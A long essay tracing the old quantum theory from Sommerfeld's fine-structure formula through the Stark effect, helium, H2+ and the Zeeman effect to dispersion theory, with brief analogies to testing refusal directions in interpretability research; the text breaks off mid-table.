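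Barley, Ruffing and Suslov (2025), in *Old Quantum Mechanics by Bohr and Sommerfeld from a Modern Perspective*, go through the calculation step by step. In effect, relativity replaces n_φ with the slightly smaller number √(n_φ² − α²Z²), where Z is the charge of the nucleus in units of e. The energy is

E = mc²[1 + α²Z²/(n_r + √(n_φ² − α²Z²))²]^(−1/2).

This E includes the electron's rest energy mc², which is about 511,000 eV. Sommerfeld's academy paper contained only long series approximations. His assistant Wilhelm Lenz worked out the compact formula while serving on the Western Front and sent it to him in March 1916.

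Now n_r and n_φ no longer enter only through their sum, so orbits with the same n can have different energies. For n = 2 in hydrogen, the quantity n_r + √(n_φ² − α²) is

- 0 + √(4 − α²) = 1.9999867 for the circle
- 1 + √(1 − α²) = 1.9999734 for the ellipse.

Apart from the rest energy and a tiny shift that both orbits share, the energy is −13.6 eV divided by the square of this number. The energy of the ellipse is therefore lower by about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ eV. Spectroscopists usually give this as 0.365 cm⁻¹, the difference in the number of waves per centimetre. The energy difference is about 1/42,000 of the energy of the red light.

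Because the ellipse turns, it wasn't obvious whether the angular integral in the derivation should run once around the nucleus or from one closest approach to the next. Sommerfeld carried an undetermined constant through the calculation and, according to Eckert, fixed it only with hindsight. In the meantime, he pointed out which results did not depend on the constant, such as the ratios between different splittings. Schwarzschild then justified Sommerfeld's choice using methods from celestial mechanics.

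### Paschen's measurements on ionised helium

Hydrogen was poorly suited to testing the formula because its atoms are light and move fast, and their motion blurs each line by about as much as the splitting. But the splitting grows as Z⁴, so it should be sixteen times larger in helium that has lost one electron.

Friedrich Paschen was already studying the ionised-helium line at 468.6 nm, emitted when the electron drops from n = 4 to n = 3. In November 1915 he wrote to Sommerfeld that Bohr's theory was exactly correct except for the complicated structure of this line and others like it. He suspected that the helium nucleus had its own complicated structure, which distorted the orbits. Sommerfeld doubted this and asked him to look again. Paschen replied on 30 December, delighted that the discrepancy was "theoretically required". By May 1916 he had finished his measurements and reported "wonderful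 agreement".

X-rays gave further support. An electron deep inside a heavy atom is close to a highly charged nucleus, so the same effect should be much larger there. Ivar Malmer, a doctoral student of the Swedish spectroscopist Manne Siegbahn, had found that the strongest X-ray line, Kα, has a weaker companion. Sommerfeld showed that the frequency gap between the two, divided by (Z − 1)⁴, equalled the hydrogen splitting for every element between Z = 20 and Z = 60 that had been measured. For silver (Z = 47), (Z − 1)⁴ is about 4.5 million.

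Einstein told Sommerfeld that only this work made Bohr's idea "entirely convincing". Ehrenfest congratulated him too, but regretted that the success would help a model he still found "utterly cannibalistic". Sommerfeld drew the boldest conclusion. He opens *Die Feinstruktur der Wasserstoff- und der Wasserstoff-ähnlichen Linien* (1915), which he presented in January 1916, by saying that the experiments prove that his ideas about electron orbits correspond exactly to reality.

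### Six versions of the theory

The formula gives the atom's energy levels, but predicting its spectral lines also requires knowing which jumps between levels occur and how bright each line should be. Sommerfeld's theory didn't settle this. Vickers (2018), in *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism*, draws on a 1985 study by Helge Kragh, who counted six versions of the theory between 1916 and 1926. All six had the same energy levels but different rules for intensities, including rules that forbade some jumps, and each disagreed with the observed spectrum somewhere.

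The red line of hydrogen shows how much depended on these rules. There are three orbits with n = 3 and two with n = 2, so six jumps are possible. One option is to allow all six, and another is to use the correspondence principle to restrict them. The slow turning of the ellipse adds a single frequency to the electron's motion, without overtones, which suggests that n_φ must change by exactly one. The last column of the table gives the result from the later theory, which includes spin, the electron's built-in angular momentum.

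| n_φ before and after | Every jump allowed | n_φ changes by one | Theory with spin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 → 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 → 1 | yes | no | no |
| 2 → 2 | yes | no | yes |
| 2 → 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 → 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 → 1 | yes | no | yes |
| Number of lines | 6 | 3 | 5 |

Physicists worked hard on these rules. At Bohr's suggestion, Kramers (1919) calculated intensities for the fine structure from the strengths of the vibrations in the electron's classical motion. But a line that broke the rules could be blamed on conditions in the tube. In *Zur Quantentheorie der Spektrallinien*, Sommerfeld reported that Paschen could change the relative brightness of the helium components by switching from direct current to sparks or by changing the gas pressure.

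Kragh found that physicists ignored the anomalies or explained them away. Sommerfeld, Bohr and their followers considered Paschen's confirmation so decisive that they took no contrary evidence seriously. As late as February 1925, Heisenberg wrote that the hydrogen atom was "in good shape".

Vickers thinks this confidence was largely reasonable, since every theory has some anomalies and the successes were outstanding. That seems right for the energies, which Paschen had confirmed, but less convincing for the orbits, because the problems with the intensities concerned the electron's motion. George Uhlenbeck and Samuel Goudsmit argued for spin in *Spinning Electrons and the Structure of Spectra* and said it required an essential change in the accepted explanation of the fine structure.

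### The same formula from Dirac's equation

In 1928 Paul Dirac published an equation for the electron that combined quantum mechanics with relativity, and spin followed from it without a separate assumption. Charles Galton Darwin and Walter Gordon solved the equation for hydrogen the same year. Their formula for the energies is Sommerfeld's with n_φ replaced by j + ½, where j is the total angular momentum, orbit and spin together, in units of h/2π. For each n, j + ½ takes the whole-number values from 1 to n, as n_φ did.

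The physics behind it is very different. Dirac's electron has no orbit. It behaves like a small magnet, and because it moves through the electric field of the nucleus, its energy depends on how its spin points relative to its orbital motion. This spin–orbit coupling, which Sommerfeld's model lacked, accounts for much of the fine structure. Duncan and Janssen add that Sommerfeld's angular momenta were all too large by one unit, so his electron circles the nucleus in the lowest state, where the modern one has no orbital angular momentum. His lowest level also has only one state, when it should have two because the spin can point in two directions.

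*The "Sommerfeld Puzzle" and Its Extensions* (Suslov, 2024) reports that Heisenberg called the agreement a "miracle" and that Schrödinger considered it an accident of calculation. Sommerfeld later stressed that both theories rely on special relativity. But relativity can't be the whole explanation, because a relativistic theory of electron waves without spin gives a different answer.

### The missing half quantum

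To see where the difference comes from, we need the corrected form of the phase-integral rule. Quantum mechanics describes an electron by a wave. In a stationary state, the wave has to be back in step with itself after one full circuit of the corresponding classical motion. The phase integral divided by h is the number of wave cycles in the circuit, and the old rule simply required it to be a whole number. However, the wave falls back by a quarter of a cycle at every turning point, where the classical particle stops and reverses. If there are μ turning points, the condition is ∮p dq/h − μ/4 = n, or

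∮p dq = (n + μ/4)h.

A weight on a spring has two turning points, one at each end of its swing, so μ = 2. Its phase integral is still E/ν, so E = (n + ½)hν. These are the exact levels, which the old rule missed by half a step. Something that rotates steadily in one direction has no turning points, so the old rule needs no correction.

Keppeler's *Semiclassical quantisation rules for the Dirac and Pauli equations* traces the history of this rule. Gregor Wentzel, Kramers, Léon Brillouin and Harold Jeffreys derived the correction from wave mechanics soon after the old theory was abandoned, and Joseph Keller later proved a general version. For motion in several dimensions, each independent loop of the motion has its own count μ.

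In hydrogen, the distance r swings between a nearest and a farthest point, so n_r becomes n_r + ½. The angular momentum becomes l + ½, with l starting from zero, because in three dimensions the electron also swings between a highest and a lowest latitude. Without relativity, the energy depends only on the sum of these two numbers, n_r + l + 1, which is a whole number, so Bohr's levels are unchanged. Nobody could therefore have discovered the missing halves by comparing the old rule with those levels.

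With relativity the halves do matter, because the two numbers enter the formula differently. If we add the wave correction but leave out spin, the n = 2 splitting is 12.1 × 10⁻⁵ eV, which is 8/3 of the correct value and much less accurate than the result from Sommerfeld's cruder rule.

Keppeler then adds spin. As the electron moves, its spin axis slowly turns, which shifts each quantum number by plus or minus half the number of full turns the axis makes during the circuit. In hydrogen the axis makes exactly one full turn for both the radial and the angular motion, so the corrections are ½ + ½ or ½ − ½, and the quantum numbers are whole again. They take the same values as Sommerfeld's, and the number of states is now also correct.

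Keppeler says in *Torus quantization for spinning particles* that Sommerfeld succeeded "by a freak of nature". For the angular motion, the spin makes a full turn under any force that points towards a centre. For the radial motion, the full turn is special to an electron attracted by a point charge. In Keppeler's other example, a three-dimensional oscillator with spin, the turn depends on the strength of the spin–orbit coupling and is not generally a full one, so Sommerfeld's rule would not give the right levels.

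### Luck or shared structure?

Keppeler's calculation supports a suggestion Wolfgang Yourgrau and Stanley Mandelstam made in 1968, that Sommerfeld had neglected both waves and spin, and that in hydrogen the two errors happen to cancel. *Two Wrongs Make One Right* (2025) compares the case with Paul Drude's 1900 theory of metals. Drude predicted the ratio of heat conduction to electrical conduction fairly well, although he made the electrons' heat capacity about a hundred times too large and the square of their speed about a hundred times too small.

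Lawrence Biedenharn argued in 1983 that Sommerfeld's success was "not at all a matter of blind luck". To an observer rotating with Sommerfeld's ellipse, the rosette becomes an ordinary closed ellipse. Biedenharn found a matching transformation of Dirac's equation that removes the spin in much the same way and becomes Sommerfeld's rotating viewpoint in the classical limit. He also claimed that using waves does not by itself change the answer. Vickers points out that Biedenharn showed this only without relativity. That is the case in which the halves add up to a whole number, and hydrogen also has an extra symmetry there that relativity destroys.

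Vickers still sides with Biedenharn on the main question. He is defending scientific realism, the view that impressive predictions are evidence that a theory is at least partly true, and philosophers often regard Sommerfeld's formula as the hardest case for it. He argues that the turning of the orbit plays the same role in Sommerfeld's theory as spin plays in Dirac's. In both theories the effect follows from making the mechanics relativistic, without being added by hand, and it changes the angular momentum in the same way. Against Keppeler, he objects that spin can be removed only in the semiclassical approximation, where "spin" means the turning of a classical axis, and not from Dirac's equation itself. So in his view it is misleading to speak of two separate errors.

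Vickers is right about Dirac's equation, but Sommerfeld's result can also be compared with the Klein–Gordon equation, a relativistic wave equation for particles without spin. This equation gives the splitting that is too large by a factor of 8/3, without any semiclassical approximation. Vickers rejects it as a proper relativistic theory of the electron, but it does apply to spinless particles such as the pion, and a negative pion can take an electron's place in an atom. Sommerfeld's derivation uses only the particle's mass and charge, so it would wrongly give the pion the same fine structure as an electron, adjusted for mass.

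Both sides seem to be partly right. Sommerfeld's theory, the Klein–Gordon equation and Dirac's equation all give a formula of the same form because they use the same electrical attraction and the same relativistic relation between energy and momentum. They differ in the numbers that go into the formula. Sommerfeld's whole numbers are right for the electron only because the corrections for its wave nature and its spin offset each other.

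### From an accurate prediction to a mechanism

A successful prediction supports a mechanism only to the extent that other mechanisms would have predicted something else. By this standard, the hydrogen energies are a weak test. Circular orbits alone give Bohr's levels, and so do circles with ellipses, the old rule, the corrected rule and full quantum mechanics. Sommerfeld's orbits and Dirac's spinning electron both give the fine structure. Vickers concludes that success should raise our confidence a good deal in the mathematical structure but much less in the orbits. That is sensible advice, but he admits that nobody at the time could have separated the two cleanly.

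Paschen's measurements agreed very well with Sommerfeld's formula, but measuring the same levels more precisely would have done little to test the orbits, because Dirac's theory predicts the same levels without them. It would have been more useful to test other consequences of the orbital picture, such as the brightness of the lines, the number of states in each level, or the atom's behaviour in a magnetic field, which physicists later explained with spin. Physicists had some of this evidence by the early 1920s but gave it too little weight. Bohr admitted in January 1926 that without such exact agreement they would not have been tempted to apply mechanics so crudely for so long.

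The same applies to a direction in a language model's activations that predicts refusals almost perfectly. The model may be using that direction to decide, or the direction may track something that usually accompanies refusal in the test prompts, such as violent vocabulary. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need prompts for which the two predict different results, such as harmless questions about violent films, rather than thousands more prompts of the same kind. Interpretability researchers can also measure the intermediate steps, which Sommerfeld could not. Such measurements exposed Drude's errors by showing that electrons contributed far less to the heat capacity of metals than he had assumed.

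Cancelling errors also make progress harder to recognise. When Schrödinger tried a relativistic wave equation in 1925, he was right to use waves, but his equation left out spin and so gave a worse fine structure than Sommerfeld's orbits. Anyone judging by fine structure alone would have gone back to the orbits. If a well-motivated correction to an interpretability method lowers its accuracy, the correction may be wrong, or the original method may have contained a second error that hid the first.

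## The Stark effect, helium and the Zeeman effect: where the rules worked and where they failed

Sommerfeld presented his fine-structure formula in January 1916. By the end of March, two other physicists had used his phase integrals to explain how an electric field splits hydrogen's lines. In 1923 Born and Heisenberg applied the rules to helium more systematically than anyone before them and got the wrong energies. The rules had hardly changed since 1916, so the different results must come from differences between the problems.

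### The Stark effect

Johannes Stark discovered in 1913 that a strong electric field splits each hydrogen line into many components. In Bohr's model of circular orbits, a field could shift an energy level, but it was unclear why the level should split. Sommerfeld's elliptical orbits offered a reason, because a field can shift orbits of the same energy by different amounts.

Karl Schwarzschild, an astronomer, and Paul Epstein, a former student of Sommerfeld's, worked this out independently. According to Duncan and Janssen (2014), *The Stark effect in the Bohr-Sommerfeld theory and in Schrödinger's wave mechanics*, Epstein gave Sommerfeld his solution on 21 March 1916, and a letter from Schwarzschild with virtually the same solution arrived later that day. Schwarzschild had fallen ill while serving on the Russian front, and he died on 11 May, the day his paper appeared.

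The main difficulty was to find suitable coordinates. Let r be the electron's distance from the nucleus and z its position along the field. Both men used ξ = r + z and η = r − z, together with the angle φ around the field's axis. In these coordinates, ξ and η each swing between a smallest and a largest value, while φ goes round and round. Each coordinate has its own phase integral, so there are three quantum numbers, nξ, nη and nφ, and their sum is Bohr's n. A weak field of strength F then changes the energy of an orbit by

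ΔE = CFn(nξ − nη), where C = 3h²/(8π²em).

C is 1.5 times the electron's charge multiplied by the radius of Bohr's smallest orbit. The shift is therefore the energy of a charge whose average position, measured along the field, is 1.5n(nξ − nη) of those radii from the nucleus, so only lopsided orbits shift in energy.

For a field of 100,000 volts per centimetre, roughly what Stark used, CF is 7.9 × 10⁻⁴ eV. The orbit with (nξ, nη, nφ) = (2, 0, 1) has n = 3, so its energy rises by 3 × 2 = 6 CF. The orbit (1, 0, 1) has n = 2, so its energy rises by 2 × 1 = 2 CF. A jump from the first to the second gives light with 4 CF of extra energy, or 3.2 × 10⁻³ eV, which moves hydrogen's red line from 656.3 to 655.2 nm. This shift is about seventy times the fine-structure splitting, so Schwarzschild and Epstein could ignore relativity.

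The n = 3 orbits have shifts of 0, ±3 and ±6 units and the n = 2 orbits have shifts of 0 and ±2, which makes fifteen possible frequencies. Stark had clearly seen nine of them. Epstein excluded the other six using Sommerfeld's rule that no quantum number may increase in a jump. Other hydrogen lines broke this rule, so he relaxed it to let nφ increase by one. Kramers later used the correspondence principle instead and correctly predicted that the six missing components existed but were too faint for Stark to have noticed.

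Epstein wrote that even "our conservative colleagues" could not deny the force of these results. This was fair for the frequencies, since quantum mechanics gives the same formula for weak fields. But Kramers's estimates of the components' brightness were only roughly right, and in 1926 Schrödinger and Epstein got clearly better ones from wave mechanics.

### Why quantise phase integrals?

Schwarzschild had recognised Sommerfeld's phase integrals as the action variables of celestial mechanics. Astronomers liked these variables because they stay constant during the motion and make its frequencies easy to find.

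If someone slowly shortens the string of a gently swinging pendulum, its energy and frequency both rise, but the ratio E/ν, which is the phase integral, stays the same. If a quantum rule allowed only certain fixed energies, the pendulum would drift from an allowed energy into the forbidden gap above it. Under the rule E/ν = nh, it stays in an allowed state throughout. Because n is a whole number and cannot change gradually, the quantity set equal to nh should be one that slow changes do not alter.

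Ehrenfest made this the basis of his adiabatic principle. After reading Schwarzschild and Epstein, he asked whether each of their phase integrals had the same property, and his student Jan Burgers proved in 1917 that it does. So when an experimenter slowly switches on an electric field, nξ, nη and nφ keep their values while the energy changes.

The rules also required the motion to be separable, which physicists could check before calculating. Motion is separable if, in some set of coordinates, each coordinate goes through its own cycle, with a momentum that depends on that coordinate alone. Without such coordinates there are no separate phase integrals to quantise. Einstein warned in 1917 that many systems are not separable in any coordinates. This is generally true of three bodies that all act on one another, such as the nucleus and two electrons of a helium atom.

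### Different orbits with the same energy

Hydrogen without a field has the opposite problem, because it is separable in more than one set of coordinates. Duncan and Janssen (2014) compare the results in *The trouble with orbits*. The energies agree in every case, but the orbits can differ. For n = 2, Sommerfeld's coordinates r and φ give a circle and an ellipse half as wide as it is long. The coordinates ξ, η and φ give the same circle, but an ellipse 0.71 times as wide as it is long. For n = 3, one combination of quantum numbers does not fix a shape, since the angular momentum can lie anywhere between one and three units of h/2π.

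Anyone who took the orbits literally therefore had to accept that even the weakest electric field would change their shape substantially. Epstein noticed this and found it unacceptable. He and Sommerfeld hoped that a theory including both relativity and the field would single out one set of coordinates, but they had little reason for this hope, because adding effects usually makes a problem inseparable. According to *Putting probabilities first. How Hilbert space generates and constrains them* (2019), the old theory lacked the resources to solve this difficulty, and no one addressed it.

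A partial answer was to argue that only n should be quantised when there is no field, because the electron's motion then has only one frequency. That removes the disagreement between coordinate systems. However, the ellipse can then have any shape until a field appears, but only a few shapes afterwards, however weak the field is. The difficulty disappears in quantum mechanics because the two coordinate systems give two sets of waves, and each wave in one set is a sum of waves from the other.

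In an electric field, an electron on an orbit with nφ = 0 eventually hits the nucleus, so physicists excluded these orbits with a separate rule that the phase integrals did not require. *Rise and premature fall of the old quantum theory* (Bucher, 2008) describes how Pauli showed that this rule conflicts with the adiabatic principle. When hydrogen is in perpendicular electric and magnetic fields, slow changes in the fields could turn an allowed orbit into one that runs into the nucleus, which the adiabatic principle permits and the separate rule forbids. This conflict supports Vickers's view that the theory became inconsistent only when physicists added the adiabatic principle.

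The exclusion rule compensated for another mistake. In wave mechanics, n is equal to nξ + nη + |m| + 1, where m replaces nφ and can be zero. The extra 1 is the sum of two halves that the old rules left out, one for the oscillation in ξ and one for the oscillation in η. The old orbits with nφ = 1 therefore correspond to states with m = 0, which are allowed. By forbidding nφ = 0, physicists had kept the right set of energies but mislabeled the states.

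### Helium

In Bohr's 1913 model of helium, the two electrons sit at opposite ends of a diameter and circle the nucleus together. The nucleus attracts each electron with a force of 2e²/r². The other electron is 2r away and repels it with a force of e²/4r². Each electron therefore moves as if it were alone with a nucleus of charge 7/4. In its lowest orbit, its share of the energy is −13.6 × (7/4)² eV, so the total is

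−2 × 13.6 × (7/4)² = −83.3 eV.

With one electron gone, the other is bound by 4 × 13.6 = 54.4 eV. Removing the first electron should therefore take 83.3 − 54.4 = 28.9 eV, but the measured value is 24.6 eV.

At first it was not clear how bad this was. *An experimental determination of the ionisation potential for electrons in helium*, a 1919 paper, reports that several experimenters had found about 20 volts. Bohr suggested that they had not removed the electron completely. He was right, because just lifting one electron to the next level takes 19.8 eV. The accepted value was 25.4 ± 0.25 eV by 1922 and about 24.5 eV soon afterwards.

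Physicists then tried other arrangements of the electrons. They preferred symmetrical ones because helium should react chemically if one electron were further out than the other, and it does not (Gimeno and Xipell, 2025, *Blurred orbits and blurred particles*). Their favourite was a pair of circular orbits that cross at an angle. Robert Millikan's experiments with alpha particles supported this arrangement by indicating that both electrons spend much of their time in the same part of the atom.

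Kramers published a calculation for the crossed orbits in 1923. *The theory of two-electron atoms*, by Tanner, Richter and Rost, lists his total energy as −2.762 atomic units, or −75.2 eV. Subtracting the 54.4 eV leaves an ionisation energy of 20.7 eV, which is nearly 4 eV too low. John Van Vleck had obtained the same figure in 1922. After ten years of work, the error was almost as large as Bohr's, but in the opposite direction. The result would still have looked like a success if compared with the measurements of 1919.

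One calculation from this period did give the right ionization potential for helium. In October 1922 Heisenberg wrote to Sommerfeld about a model in which the two electrons move on ellipses pointing in opposite directions, with one electron near the nucleus while the other is far away. He used a quantum number of ½ and found 24.6 volts. Pauli and Bohr rejected the half-integer, and Heisenberg never published the result. Tanner and colleagues regard the agreement as accidental, because his approximation method was unsuitable for two electrons with the same period.

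Born and Heisenberg then turned to excited helium, in which one electron is much further from the nucleus than the other. They used the perturbation methods of astronomy, treating the force between the electrons as a small correction, and went through the possible combinations of orbits. They called the outcome "completely negative". They concluded that either the quantum conditions were wrong or the electrons did not obey the equations of mechanics.

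### The hydrogen molecule ion

H₂⁺, a hydrogen molecule that has lost one of its two electrons, is a simpler test. Its two nuclei are so heavy that one can treat them as fixed, which leaves a single electron moving around them. This problem is separable, so Einstein's warning does not apply.

Pauli worked on the hydrogen molecular ion for his doctorate. He found a lowest energy of −7.1 eV, but later experiments gave −16.3 eV. A hydrogen atom and a separate nucleus have a total energy of −13.6 eV, so by Pauli's calculation the molecule should tend to fall apart. He also found a distance between the nuclei that was nearly three times the actual one.

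Citing a rule of Bohr's, Pauli had discarded orbits that bring the electron arbitrarily close to a nucleus, and this was probably a large part of the trouble. In the true lowest state the electron does not rotate about the line joining the nuclei, and Pauli had excluded orbits of that kind. Bucher identifies Pauli's solution as an approximation to an excited state. In 1979 Strand and Reinhardt repeated the calculation with the corrected semiclassical rule, which includes the missing halves. Tanner and colleagues report that the 1979 results agreed with quantum mechanics to within a fraction of a percent.

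Bucher goes further and argues that the old theory's main fault was its ban on collisions with the nucleus rather than the idea of orbits. The ban was certainly a mistake, but Bucher's repaired theory also needs new values for the angular momentum, which he takes from experiment and has not derived from the quantum conditions.

### The anomalous Zeeman effect

A magnetic field also splits spectral lines, as Pieter Zeeman discovered in 1896. An orbiting electron acts as a small magnet, and in the old theory the field changes its energy by m units, where m is a whole number and the unit is proportional to the field. Since m can change by at most one in a jump, every line should split into three, with shifts of −1, 0 and +1 units. Hendrik Lorentz had already predicted the same pattern from classical physics.

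Many lines do something else, which physicists called the anomalous Zeeman effect. One of sodium's two yellow lines splits into four components, shifted by ±2/3 and ±4/3 of a unit. From 1921 Alfred Landé fitted such patterns by changing the rule in two ways. He allowed m to be half-integral, and he multiplied the energy by a factor g that depends on the level:

ΔE = gm units.

For this sodium line, both levels have m = ±½. The lower level has g = 2, so it splits into levels shifted by +1 and −1. The upper level has g = 2/3, so its shifts are +1/3 and −1/3. The four possible jumps give exactly the observed shifts. Half-integers are needed because whole numbers running from −l to +l always give an odd number of levels, but each level here splits into two.

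Landé also found a general formula for g. In today's notation it is

g = 1 + [j(j + 1) + s(s + 1) − l(l + 1)]/[2j(j + 1)],

where l is the outer electron's orbital quantum number, j belongs to the total angular momentum, and s is ½ for sodium. Landé attributed s to the core of the atom, meaning the nucleus and inner electrons. The core had to be twice as magnetic as its angular momentum would normally make it, and nobody could say why. Pauli showed in 1925 that the core could not be responsible. Later that year Uhlenbeck and Goudsmit proposed that the electron itself spins. Landé's formula survived with s as the electron's spin, and only his account of where s came from had to go.

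In 1919 Sommerfeld praised the theories of the Stark and Zeeman effects as among the field's greatest achievements. The two theories fared so differently because a magnetic field acts directly on the spin and an electric field does not. In the strong fields Stark used, leaving spin out of the theory caused no noticeable error. Nobody could have seen this in 1919 because spin had not yet been discovered.

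### What was wrong in each case

According to physicists today, some of these failures occurred because the theory lacked an ingredient, others because its mechanics was wrong, and others because physicists applied the right kind of rule badly.

| Problem | Later diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Anomalous Zeeman effect | The theory lacked spin. |
| Orbits that depend on the coordinates | The mechanics was wrong, because electrons have no definite orbits. |
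| Allowed orbits that turn into excluded ones | Physicists excluded orbits they should have kept, since the missing halves hid their role. |
| Energy of H₂⁺ | Physicists left out the halves and discarded the relevant orbits. |
| Lowest energy of helium | Physicists left out the halves and relied on a single orbit. |
| Excited helium | The theory lacked the exclusion principle and spin, and its mechanics was wrong. |

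Excited helium shows how these explanations can overlap. Its lines form two separate sets, with hardly any jumps between the energy levels of one set and those of the other. Heisenberg explained this in 1926. If one electron is in state A and the other in state B, swapping them gives the same energy. Quantum mechanics combines the two arrangements by adding them or subtracting one from the other. The electrons' repulsion contributes J + K in one case and J − K in the other, where J is the ordinary average repulsion and K comes from the swap. A model that follows each electron along its own path has no K. Spin and the exclusion principle, which forbids two electrons from having all the same quantum numbers, determine which combinations occur.

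The lowest state of helium is the most disputed case. Leopold and Percival argued in 1980 that the old theory had no intrinsic fault here. *Semi-classical model and assessment of the two-electron atomic system energy* (Ramos-Grez, Bañados-BaySchmith and Meyer-Larraín, 2025) summarises their argument that physicists had merely left out the half-integers and lacked a systematic way to find the best model. The table below gives the ionisation energies from several calculations, most converted from the total energies that Tanner and colleagues list.

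| Calculation | Ionisation energy (eV) |
|---|---|
| Bohr 1913, two electrons on one circle | 28.9 |
| Heisenberg 1922, opposed ellipses and half-integers | 24.6 |
| Kramers 1923, crossed circles | 20.7 |
| Unsöld 1927, quantum mechanics in a crude approximation | 20.4 |
| Hylleraas 1929, quantum mechanics in a refined approximation | 24.6 |
| Leopold and Percival 1980, semiclassical with half-integers | 22.9 |
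| Ezra and colleagues 1991, one orbit | 29.9 |
| Ezra and colleagues 1991, many orbits combined | 25.4 |
| Measured | 24.6 |

Leopold and Percival came closer to the measurement than Kramers did, but their method still assumes that the motion is nearly separable. Much of helium's classical motion is chaotic, and in a typical case one electron escapes after a few revolutions. Ezra and colleagues therefore combined the contributions of many periodic orbits, using a formula that physicists derived from quantum mechanics in the 1970s. Their result is within 1 eV of the measurement, but the most important orbit alone gives a worse answer than Bohr's ring.

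So classical orbits do contain enough information to get close to the right energy. But physicists in 1923 did more than misapply their rules. Those rules assigned one orbit to each state, and the old theory included no instruction to combine many orbits and no method for weighting them.

### Could anyone have told in 1923?

Physicists could not have determined what was wrong from the helium energies alone. Unsöld's calculation was slightly less accurate than Kramers's even though it used the correct theory, and Heisenberg's 1922 model matched the measurement despite using an unsuitable method.

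A better sign was how the answer changed as people refined the calculation. In quantum mechanics, any trial wave gives an energy at or above the true one, so a lower result is always better. As Hylleraas added more adjustable terms, the energy converged. In the old theory, a more elaborate model moved the answer from 4 eV too high to 4 eV too low, and no rule determined which model to try next. By 1923 the old theory's results were good evidence against its treatment of helium, although they did not show what was wrong with it.

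The half-integers in Heisenberg's helium model and in Landé's work on the Zeeman effect had different causes. Landé's came from spin, while the halves needed for helium and H₂⁺ come from the wave nature of the electron. They were a misleading clue because they appeared at about the same time, which made it natural to look for one explanation. Bohr and Pauli thought that the laws of motion had to change, Heisenberg thought that the quantum numbers did, and each side was partly right. Van Vleck was more cautious in 1922, writing that physicists might have to revise their ideas of the quantum theory or of the electron itself. Born and Heisenberg's two options did not include a new property of the electron.

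The most informative case was probably H₂⁺. It has one electron, so neither the exclusion principle nor repulsion between electrons could explain a wrong result. Spin hardly affects its energy, and the motion is separable. A clear failure would therefore have pointed to the quantum conditions, the excluded orbits or the mechanics. But when Pauli did his calculation, experimenters were not yet certain that the molecule was stable, and its precise energy was not known until a few years later.

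A physicist in 1923 could therefore have known roughly where to distrust the rules without knowing why they failed. Helium's lack of separability was a warning, although the rules also failed for H₂⁺, which is separable. Interpretability researchers have no such check for linear methods, but they can look for the cause of a failure more directly. When a refusal direction fails on new requests, they can build a small network in which refusal depends on one known direction and run the same extraction method on it. If the method fails there too, the extraction is at fault.

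## From light dispersion to matrix mechanics, 1921–1925: how the rules were replaced

The rules that replaced the old ones came from work on how gases refract light, a less prominent problem than helium. Calculations based on orbits also gave wrong predictions for refraction, but here experiments showed which number in the formula was wrong and what it should have been.

### The wrong frequencies

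A prism separates colours because glass bends violet light more than red. This dependence of refraction on frequency is called dispersion. Refraction normally increases with frequency, but it drops steeply very close to a frequency that the material absorbs. Physicists call this drop anomalous dispersion.

In the 1890s Lorentz explained dispersion by treating the electrons in matter as charges on springs, and Paul Drude developed the theory further. Suppose that light of frequency ν and field strength E shakes a charge whose natural frequency is ν₀. The charge then oscillates at frequency ν, and the strength of its oscillation (its dipole moment) is

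e²E/[4π²m(ν₀² − ν²)].

The oscillating charge emits its own waves, which combine with the original light and change its speed through the material. When ν is close to ν₀, the denominator is nearly zero, so the response is very large, and it changes sign as ν passes ν₀. The formula for a real material has one such term for each natural frequency. The theory fitted the measurements well as long as physicists set the natural frequencies equal to those of the absorption lines.

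Bohr's atom has no springs, so in 1915 Peter Debye and Sommerfeld assumed instead that light pushes an electron slightly off its orbit and that these small deviations radiate in the classical way. In their theory, a tiny disturbance of the electron's motion produced light even though its huge acceleration around the nucleus did not. The theory also gave the wrong frequencies for the anomalies. In hydrogen's n = 2 state the electron circles the nucleus 8.2 × 10¹⁴ times per second, so the anomalies should appear at that frequency and its multiples. The lowest of these is in the ultraviolet, at 365 nm, but in 1908 Rudolf Ladenburg and Stanislaw Loria had found an anomaly at hydrogen's red line, at 656 nm.

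Duncan and Janssen describe the objections in *On the verge of Umdeutung in Minnesota*. The Swedish physicist Carl Wilhelm Oseen wrote in 1915 that one had to choose between Bohr's atom and Lorentz's electron theory. Bohr agreed, and argued in a paper he withdrew in 1916 that dispersion must depend on the same unknown mechanism as the quantum jumps. Epstein, who had helped explain the Stark effect, worked through the orbit calculation in 1922 and declared the approach untenable.

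Physicists had tolerated the mismatch between the frequency of the light an atom emits and the frequency of its electron's orbit, because Bohr's theory left the jumps between states unexplained. The mismatch was harder to excuse in dispersion, because an atom can refract light without jumping to another state, yet it responds most strongly at the frequencies of those jumps.

### Ladenburg counts jumps instead of electrons

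Lorentz's theory also had a problem. The size of an anomaly depends on how many charges oscillate at its frequency, so physicists could count the charges by measuring refraction. They expected roughly one per atom, but Ladenburg and Loria found one for every 50,000 hydrogen molecules at the red line, and other measurements gave one for every 200 molecules of sodium vapour.

In 1921 Ladenburg, an experimenter in Breslau, found a new meaning for these numbers in Einstein's radiation theory of 1916–17. There, an atom in light of energy density ρ has a probability Bρ per second of absorbing light and jumping to a higher state. An atom in a higher state has a probability A per second of dropping to a lower one without outside influence. Capellmann (2016), in *The Development of Elementary Quantum Theory from 1900 to 1927*, notes that Einstein considered it a weakness that the theory left the timing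 of jumps to chance.

Ladenburg calculated in two ways how fast matter absorbs energy. A charge on a spring that can move in all three directions absorbs πe²ρ/m per second. One of Einstein's atoms absorbs hνBρ per second on average. Setting these equal shows how many of Lorentz's oscillators one atom is worth at frequency ν:

f = mhνB/(πe²).

This number need not be whole, since it measures the probability of a jump. The tiny count at hydrogen's red line also made sense, because an atom can absorb that light only if it is in the n = 2 state, and very few atoms are.

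The derivation combined two incompatible models of matter, and Ladenburg gave no reason why the two should absorb at the same rate. He put the line frequencies into the denominator only to fit the measurements. His friend Fritz Reiche, a theorist who helped him, later recalled that they had thought this step "completely self-evident". Few theorists besides Bohr took much notice of the paper. The formula was correct only for atoms in their lowest state.

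### Kramers translates a classical formula

Kramers, Bohr's assistant in Copenhagen, found the general formula by the end of 1923. He started with very large orbits, for which classical physics ought to be right, and calculated how light disturbs them. He then translated the classical result into a quantum one by making three replacements. The attributions below follow the second part of Duncan and Janssen's *On the verge of Umdeutung in Minnesota*.

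| In the classical formula | In the quantum formula | Who introduced the step |
|---|---|---|
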